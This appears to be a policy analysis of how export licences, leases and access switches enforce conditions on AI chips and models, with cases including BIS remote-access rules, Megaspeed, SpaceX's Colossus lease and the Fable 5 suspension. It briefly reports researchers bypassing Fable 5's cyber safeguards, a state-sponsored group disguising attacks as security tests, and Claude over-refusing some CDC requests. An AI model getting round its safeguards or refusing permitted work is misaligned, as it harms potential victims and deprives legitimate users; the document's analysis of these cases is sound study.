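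BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the chips were going, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention renting. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but apparently not to sell to a Malaysian company with Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, which National Law Review attributes to data centres built to serve China and probably to some smuggling.

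BIS now claims that the 2023 rule always covered a data centre's main remote user, which Holland & Knight takes to mean a user with more than half of the computing power. The Shenzhen developer rented 30% of the Malaysian company's chips, so the supplier would not have broken the rule even on this reading. If the developer had rented 1,200 chips, the supplier might have broken it, though few people thought the rule covered such users. BIS could have explained this reading in its May 2026 guidance, but it did not mention remote users there, and it told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had.

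### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to limit the number of chips in each country through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups, as Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could have unlimited chips, unless they had a parent company in a country such as China. BIS would normally refuse licences for 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and for Macau. Every other country got a default quota of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer each year needed no licence.

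A Malaysian company could still have rented chips to Chinese customers under this system, but the quota would have limited how many chips it had available to rent.

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). BIS argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also warned the public about the possible consequences of letting Chinese AI models run on American chips, but it set no limit on renting computing power.

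BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months. In the meantime the old rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, mixed in with earlier requirements that BIS still enforced. Some exporters could not tell which requirements BIS was enforcing and asked, so BIS issued its May 2026 guidance.

### How the remote-access rule works

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

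Suppose a Japanese company with data centres in Tokyo and Osaka wants to buy another 1,000 H100s. Its supplier has to work out whether the sale needs a licence.

The supplier first checks which of the data centres' customers are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The checks have to cover indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese developer cannot escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Work done on a Chinese company's behalf also counts, so if a Korean customer is training a model for a company in Beijing, the Korean customer's chips go into the total.

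Next comes the arithmetic. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips that these customers can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the data centre can let Chinese customers use 757 of them, which add up to 11,984,824. One more brings the total to 12,000,656. The TPP figures that National Law Review gives for other chips lead to these limits:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
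|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

Operators with several kinds of chip have to add up the computing power of all of them. If Chinese customers use 500 H100s and 113 B200s, the total is 11,984,000, and one more B200 would put it over the limit. The limit stays the same as chips get faster, so it will take fewer chips to reach it with each generation. Commerce had to keep raising its computer thresholds in the 1990s and early 2000s for the same reason.

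Suppose the Japanese company rents 450 H100s to one Chinese customer in Tokyo and 350 to another in Osaka. Each site is well below the limit, but together they provide 12,665,600 TPP. The rule counts the two sites together if they are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources and workloads as one system over a physical or digital connection. If they are linked, the supplier needs a licence for the new chips, even if the company plans to use all 1,000 of them for Japanese hospitals. The company could avoid this requirement by renting 43 fewer chips to its Chinese customers.

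The limit applies to data centres rather than to their customers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run a separate job on each set without any operator exceeding the limit. If the developer connected the sets to train one large model, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked.

#### What the supplier has to know

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS presumes knowledge if the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence.

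BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of refusal that applies to many sales to China. But the rule does not list the factors BIS will consider, as The Legal 500 notes, so an operator has little idea how many Chinese customers it can have and still get its chips. Data centres do not need a licence if they provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on a social network, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. To enforce that limit, BIS would have to find out whether the customer was also using the chips for other purposes, such as training a chatbot.

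#### Changes after delivery

The rule still applies after the chips are installed. If the Japanese company had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but later rents 758 H100s to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though no chip has moved, and the company would need a licence first. The National Law Review adds that the supplier must warn the buyer about this at the time of sale.

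Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no reply. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such an operator would break by carrying on.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce may also use import restrictions or the Entity List against countries that tolerate evasion. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

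### Identifying cloud customers

A Chinese company can still try to rent chips in American data centres. The November rule does not cover these chips because they are not exported.

An earlier proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers. Commerce issued it in January 2024, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. National Law Review (2024) traces the idea to an order on cyberattacks that President Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal would also have let Commerce prohibit or restrict access to American cloud services.

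The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to find out who was renting their chips, wherever the chips were. The November rule requires the same information from foreign operators as a condition of supplying them with chips, and an operator over the limit needs a licence to buy more. Neither measure works well if the customer is a front company, as two firms named in Nvidia's H200 applications may have been.

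### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. By comparison, 758 H100s would have cost about $26 million at their launch price.

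Renting chips to Alibaba was not in itself a breach on the usual reading of the rules. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that investigators have looked at whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China and at who owned it. Ownership matters because the 2023 rule covers companies with a Chinese parent, even if the chips never leave Singapore. There could be a further breach on BIS's new reading if Alibaba was using more than half of a data centre.

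#### From suspicion to blacklist

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal part of the investigation. These dates come from a statement the two departments published on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the statement. BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November.

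The investigation began in 2024, and the listing came 23 to 35 months later, depending on the month it began. Nvidia stopped selling about a month after Commerce asked for its records, and BIS made the listing 17 months after that.

A seller can act faster because it does not have to publish a notice or give reasons, but its ban may have gaps. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 approvals, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia banned it, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). McGuire asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. BIS put both on the Entity List in November.

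Commerce has not explained why it waited. The joint statement does not mention the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but the decision belonged to Commerce: "Commerce BIS has the pen." MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter on 15 November, accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

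Investigators sometimes hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed must have known about the investigation once agents had interviewed its chief executive. The investigators may also have wanted better evidence, but BIS eventually listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. BIS could have acted in mid-2025 if it had the same evidence of risk then, but outsiders do not know what evidence it had.

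The listed companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, called the listing "erroneous" and said its unit had never diverted restricted chips. The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed when BIS listed it. Singapore police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. But they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

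Therefore, nobody has established that Megaspeed broke a condition. BIS cut off the company's supply as a precaution, after allowing it for more than a year while investigators looked into the same suspicion.

#### What the listing stops

Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies any technology covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one. Goods already on their way have 30 days to arrive, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

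McGuire argues that the listing will do almost nothing, because BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends it to more products made abroad. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most advanced chips, since a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. Slower foreign-made chips may still reach Megaspeed. The listing also makes a practical difference in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the November rule alone would have left Megaspeed subject to case-by-case review.

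Like the revoked licence in the earlier example, the listing affects new supplies but leaves Megaspeed with the chips it has. Governments of the countries where those chips are can do more. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, which could put chips already there out of use. If Megaspeed still provides Alibaba with more computing power than the November rule allows, it will need a licence by February to continue.

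### Smuggling charges

Prosecutors have moved against individual smugglers. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips out of the United States. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the smugglers used other people to buy H100s and H200s, stored them in American warehouses, relabelled them with a fake brand name and declared them as generic computer parts. One defendant allegedly helped stage fake inspections to mislead US officials about where the chips had gone.

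Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiracy. President Trump announced the licensed sales of H200s to China the same day.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, in another case. By November the Justice and Commerce departments had counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling.

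### Years from breach to fine

BIS's fines on exporters give a better idea of how long punishment takes, although none of the recent ones was for renting out AI chips. The next table shows how long after the first and last alleged breaches BIS announced each fine. The Exyte case comes from Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026), the Lambda case from Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), and the others from BIS.

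| Company and conduct | Fine | Since first breach | Since last breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence: chip-design tools for a Chinese military university and a linked company, 2015–21 | $95 million, July 2025 | 9 years 10 months | 4 years 5 months |
| Exyte: caused distributors to supply a listed Chinese chipmaker, 2021–22 | $1.5 million, January 2026 | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Applied Materials: chipmaking machines sent to a listed Chinese company through South Korea, 2021–22 | $252 million, February 2026 | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 4 years |
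| Bosch: sensors and car software for Huawei, 2020–24 | $36 million, June 2026 | 5 years 9 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Lambda Research: design software and updates for Huawei's Japanese unit and another listed company, 2021–25 | $2 million, October 2026 | 5 years 6 months | 1 year 2 months |

BIS may not have suspected a breach for much of this time. Bosch and Exyte reported themselves, and the announcements do not include the date BIS first heard of the other cases, so the delays cannot be compared directly with the 23 to 35 months for Megaspeed, which run from the start of an investigation. The delays do show how long after breaking a rule an exporter can expect to be penalized.

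The fines can be heavy. Applied Materials paid twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Bosch, which had cooperated, paid half, and agreed separately to give up profits.

Delay makes even a heavy fine less of a deterrent. Suppose an exporter makes a 40% profit on an illegal sale and would have to pay twice the sale's value if BIS caught and punished it. Legal costs and reputational damage aside, the exporter does better to comply only if the chance of punishment is above 20%. If the fine comes five years later and the exporter discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine is worth only 1.24 times the sale's value, and the chance has to be above about 32%. A fine of half the sale's value, paid five years later, would be worth only 31% of that value today. That is less than the profit, so the exporter would gain from the illegal sale even if it were certain to be fined.

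These fines also fall on the seller, as the one for the IBM computers at Sarov did, and the buyer keeps what it received. AI chips are most valuable in their first few years, and a customer could spend those years training models while BIS was still preparing its case against the supplier.

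## Suspending access to data centres and AI models

Unlike a company that buys chips, one that rents them or uses a model on a developer's servers can lose access within minutes, because the server operator can cut it off.

Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s for two years at $4 million a month. After six months, the owner can still cut off the remaining 18 months of use, but it would lose up to $72 million in rent, less whatever a new tenant paid. The customer would also keep the results of its work, including any model it had already trained and copied elsewhere. The power to suspend access is therefore useful only if the owner knows when to use it and can afford to.

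### SpaceX's right to take back Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had earlier acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete with Claude. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces posts in which Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps for humanity, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

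Nobody has shown that this condition is in the contract. The day after the press release, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the release did not include it. SpaceX did not file the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the main terms from both companies' filings, and none of those terms mentions harm.

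Musk did not define harm or say who would judge it. Willison presumes that Musk would, which would make it hard to predict when the condition would apply. In February, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Musk accused Claude of hating several groups, including men and heterosexuals. Three months later, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he was "impressed". Anthropic cannot learn much from this change of opinion about what it would have to avoid.

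#### An exit that needs no breach

SpaceX could end the lease more simply, by giving notice. Its prospectus for investors, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 but that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The final prospectus, in June, added that neither could give notice during the first three months. Musk had meanwhile called the deal a 180-day lease. The terms match his description if he was adding the 90 days' notice to the first three months, although The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* puts the notice period after the 180 days.

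Under the notice clause, SpaceX would not have to prove, or even claim, that Claude had harmed anyone. Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting a short lease, writing that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. By contrast, most of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

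Ninety days' notice is too long, however, if the harm is real. If someone were using Claude to attack a power grid, a supplier bound by that notice period could not stop the attack in time. SpaceX could physically cut the connection on the first day, but it might owe Anthropic a great deal of money if the contract did not give it the right to do so.

Without a tenant, SpaceX would also lose $1.25 billion a month in rent, or $3.75 billion over three months. It told the SEC that it could easily find other customers because compute was scarce, and Google also bought capacity from it. SpaceX might find it harder to use the data centre for its own work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites because of delays in the connection and mismatched chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*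 cites a report by The Information that xAI had been using only 11% of its chips' potential before the lease.

#### After the first six months

The 180 days, counted from the announcement on 6 May, ended on 2 November. By then the two companies had expanded the lease. According to Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, the lease could cost up to $120.5 billion into 2029, and payments would rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

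The new terms also made it harder to end the arrangement. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August and ended it by early November. Now neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If Musk had decided in mid-November that Claude was harming humanity, SpaceX would still have had to keep Anthropic in the data centre until at least April under the published terms.

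SpaceX has come to depend on income from renting out computing power. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Anthropic also depends on the computing power, and warns in its prospectus that a shortage would put its ability to train and offer models at significant risk. It buys from several suppliers and has started to arrange its own data centres, which should make any one supplier's threat to suspend access less serious over time.

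On 11 November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. According to it, the SpaceX contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. When Infobae covered this on 17 November, nobody had reported a cancellation notice.

SpaceX has not accused Anthropic of breaching the condition about harm, so it is unclear from the lease whether SpaceX would enforce it. Six months after Musk presented the power to reclaim the chips as a safeguard for humanity, SpaceX gave up an early exit in return for a much larger contract.

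### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a switch of this kind through Anthropic, the company that held it. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners that used it to defend software.

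Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

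The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, neither of which the order covered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the shutdown did little to keep that technique from attackers. Officials may still have worried that another way round the safeguards would expose abilities that only Fable 5 had.

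The shutdown was much faster than the blacklisting of Megaspeed, which took BIS at least 23 months. It was also much broader than the order required, since American users lost access too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning and without any contractual remedy. These customers lost access whether or not they had done anything wrong. Anthropic had not broken a licence condition either, because it had not needed a licence for these models until that day. The government set conditions for restoring access after the shutdown.

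#### The way back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with Fable 5 and blocks dangerous ones. If the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

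A classifier of this kind can enforce a condition one request at a time, which no export licence can do. But it also blocks legitimate work, and Anthropic admits that the new one does so more often. Suppose users send a million requests a day and 100 of them use the forbidden technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones.

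The classifier was in place before the models returned, so officials could test it first. Anthropic's other promises were about its future conduct. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. The company published a fuller list of its promises.

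| Promise | What officials can check | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards | Whether they received the model, and how it performed | Which models count, and whether Anthropic must wait for the results |
| Quick warning of serious misuse and of ways round the safeguards | Anthropic's reports, compared with what other researchers find | Cases that only Anthropic knows about |
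| Staff and computing power for joint research | What Anthropic provides | How much it has to provide |
| Work on a voluntary standard for the industry | Anthropic's contributions | Whether other companies accept the standard |

Officials can check the first promise quite easily, because they will know whether they received a model to test before its release. The second depends mostly on Anthropic's honesty. The public can verify very little, and the published list contains no deadlines or penalties.

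The government did keep the option of restoring the controls. According to Noqta, Lutnick warned in the letter lifting them that it could do so if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if "circumstances change". The second condition weakens the first, because a company has less to gain from keeping its promises if it may lose access anyway.

Even so, Anthropic had strong reasons to cooperate. Fortune (2026) points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors valued it at $965 billion, and that another shutdown could have disrupted the sale. The government would have lost much less, because the Pentagon was already replacing Anthropic's models with others.

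#### Doubts about the legal basis

Under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has long counted as an export. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and BIS had advised for years that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that no court had tested the power to control remote access to an application like Fable 5, and that the June order set no judicial precedent. Anthropic complied at once and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls, but another company might sue.

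RUSI also objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government a first look at powerful models, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for judging how serious a way round a model's safeguards is. It proposed scoring each one by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A published scale like this would let developers estimate beforehand what would lead to a shutdown.

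### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, the supplier had set conditions on the US military's use of its AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

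Anthropic had no way to enforce these two limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls them a "purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If a newspaper reported that Claude had helped to plan a strike, Anthropic could not tell from its own records what the model had done or whether anyone had used it.

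#### The failed talks

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchanged draft wording by email for three months.

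On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused but offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

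On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. The official letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

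#### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main concern was control. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such objections and would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or change an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. It also argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

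Anthropic could not change a model that the Pentagon was already running, but it could build refusals into each new version it trained. Refusals caused trouble in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. In a military operation, however, there might be no time for a fix.

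Anthropic answers that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. The Pentagon's behaviour also makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. They had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while the limits were in force. Soon after the designation, they were still negotiating a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". But the Pentagon could prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions without suspecting sabotage, and the California court accepted that it was free to choose one.

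#### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. One of the two laws covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models.

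The case in Washington, D.C., concerned the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. In April the appeals court refused to pause the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, and that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public statements.

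The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that, if the court's reading is right, software companies might be a supply-chain risk because they can cut off customers who do not pay. A government customer could then exclude a supplier for having the means to enforce its terms.

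On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

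The lawsuits concern how the government punished Anthropic for insisting on its conditions, not whether the Pentagon ever broke them. The Pentagon stopped being a customer before Anthropic had to decide whether to cut off its access over any breach.

The Pentagon depended on Claude for a while. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months after the designation, even as it stopped other contractors from using it. But by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models and would no longer rely on a single provider (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has kept to its limits and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but those limits no longer restrict most of the Pentagon's AI work.

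### When a switch is enough

Anthropic could not turn off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so in that respect they were more like delivered chips than a hosted model. Which conditions a supplier can enforce depends mainly on who runs the computers.

| Where the chips or model run | What the supplier can see | What it can stop | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the customer's data centre | Little, unless the customer reports it | Later deliveries | The chips |
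| Rented chips in the supplier's data centre | Who rents them, how many and for how long | All further use, if the contract allows | Trained models and other results |
| A model on the developer's servers | Accounts, requests and answers | One answer, one account or the whole model | The answers |
| A model on the customer's secure systems | Nothing directly | Supply of new versions | The model already installed |

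Conditions should be easiest to enforce when a developer runs its own model and doesn't depend heavily on any single customer. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It could close those accounts without asking a foreign government to admit inspectors. That sum was small for a company that earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also benefited from the decision, because it could present itself in Washington as a defender of America's lead in AI.

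Even a developer that can see every request may not recognise misuse in time. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had disguised its requests as defensive security tests. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Closing the accounts could prevent further attacks but could not recover any data the group had already stolen.

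SpaceX probably sees much less of what its tenant, Anthropic, does. It can measure how hard the chips are working, but it would need Anthropic's records to learn what Claude was telling millions of users. If Claude caused harm, Musk would probably hear about it from the news or from Anthropic. SpaceX would then have to decide whether to give up about a third of its revenue over a condition it may never have put in writing.

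The government was in a stronger position in June because it needed only one company to obey an order and could easily see whether the models were offline. It did not have to watch the users itself or give up any revenue. Although the order could stop the models, it could not separate foreign users from Americans. When a condition depends on nationality, the supplier needs a way to check users' nationality before anyone breaks the condition. Otherwise the supplier must either ignore the condition or cut off everybody.

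Suspending access also encourages customers to find alternatives. After the June order, Woodward and Rogoyski advised smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve, and RUSI expects such restrictions to push more governments towards Chinese models. A security team that lost access to an American model could already replace part of what it had lost with a downloadable model, which nobody else could switch off. In July, British and American government testers had AI models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 with their safeguards turned off.

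## Designing conditions that are more likely to be enforced

Unlike a developer, which can switch off its own model, a government that licenses chips cannot switch them off after delivery. But before the sale it can decide what the buyer must do, when the chips will arrive and who will settle disputes. These choices can strengthen any of the four steps of enforcement: stating a condition, observing conduct, deciding whether there was a breach, and withholding access. They also tend to make access slower or less attractive, which matters if the buyer has another supplier.

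### Before the first delivery

Prior actions strengthen the last step and have a better record than most conditions on AI. Nvidia needs a laboratory's certificate before it can send licensed H200s to China, the UAE produced investment plans while its licences were pending, and Anthropic built a new classifier before the US government let Fable 5 return.

Prior actions delay access, and a recipient can stop complying once access begins. Requiring equipment or software instead of promises reduces the second problem. For example, if a data-centre company must install location-checking software and show that it works before receiving any chips, the software keeps producing evidence afterwards, unlike a signed promise to keep the chips on site.

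### One shipment or five

Delivering chips in instalments gives the condition-setter something to withhold for longer. Suppose a buyer orders 100,000 chips, each worth $10,000 more to the buyer than its price. If the supplier delivers them all at once, the buyer then has no further deliveries to lose. If the supplier sends five batches of 20,000, the condition-setter can check compliance after each batch and hold back the rest. Suppose also that a breach would earn the buyer $50 million and, as in the earlier data-centre example, has a 15% chance of ending deliveries.

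| Batches delivered | Chips still to come | Value to the buyer of those chips | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | $800 million | $120 million |
| 2 | 60,000 | $600 million | $90 million |
| 3 | 40,000 | $400 million | $60 million |
| 4 | 20,000 | $200 million | $30 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

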